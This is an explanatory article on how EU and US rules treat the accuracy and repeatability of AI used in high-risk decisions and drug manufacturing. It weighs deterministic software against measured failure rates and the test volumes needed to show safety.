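Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy level in the instructions, and the system must be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, for example through a backup. The article sets no maximum error rate and doesn't require identical outputs, so a system that samples could comply if its accuracy stayed stable.

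Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight, with a warning about the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep its logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The duties cover high-risk systems, which would usually not include a program that drafts e-mails or pays invoices.

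Ordinary liability still applies. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement fare after travelling.

European medicines regulators have proposed much stricter rules for drug factories. Their draft Annex 22 to the rules on good manufacturing practice, published for consultation in July 2025, would exclude models that can give different outputs for identical inputs from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would also exclude generative AI and language models by name, so even a language model that always gave the same output for the same input would not be allowed. In less critical uses, a qualified person would have to take responsibility for the output. The models that the draft does allow would have to perform at least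 as well as the process they replace, so the factory would have to know how well that process performs.

### Repeatable software or a measured failure rate?

The draft reflects a view with a long history in engineering. Rabanser and colleagues point out that US aviation rules require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. Repeatability makes faults easier to reproduce and fix, and it also matters for fairness. Two loan applicants with identical files should get the same decision, and a bank could not defend rejecting one of them because of a random draw.

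Others argue that models shouldn't have to be repeatable, because society already accepts measured failure rates from doctors, clerks and drivers, whose work also varies. If a model makes half as many mistakes as the people it would replace, rejecting it because its outputs vary would mean accepting twice as many mistakes. Draft guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration in January 2025 is closer to this view. It covers AI that supports regulatory decisions about drugs, and it calls for more evidence the more the model influences a decision and the more serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. It doesn't rule out models that sample their outputs.

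The comparison with employees has limits. A hundred copies of a model share the same mistakes, unlike a hundred clerks. A clerk who makes a serious error can also explain it and usually remembers it the next time.

But repeatability achieves less for a language model than for flight software. A repeatable model would make the same decision on two identical loan files, but rewording a sentence in one of them might still change the outcome. Flight software is certified through analysis of what the code does, and nobody can yet analyse a language model's weights in that way.

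Much therefore depends on whether anyone can measure the failure rate well enough for the decision at hand. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000. To show this by testing alone, a model would have to handle about 300,000 representative cases without a failure, which is expensive but possible if somebody can check the answers. Such tests cannot show that a system meets aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. For the e-mail drafts, a few hundred checked examples would be enough. Where a single failure could kill people, a good average on a few thousand tests is not enough, and the decision should be made by a person or by software that engineers can analyse, with a language model at most advising.
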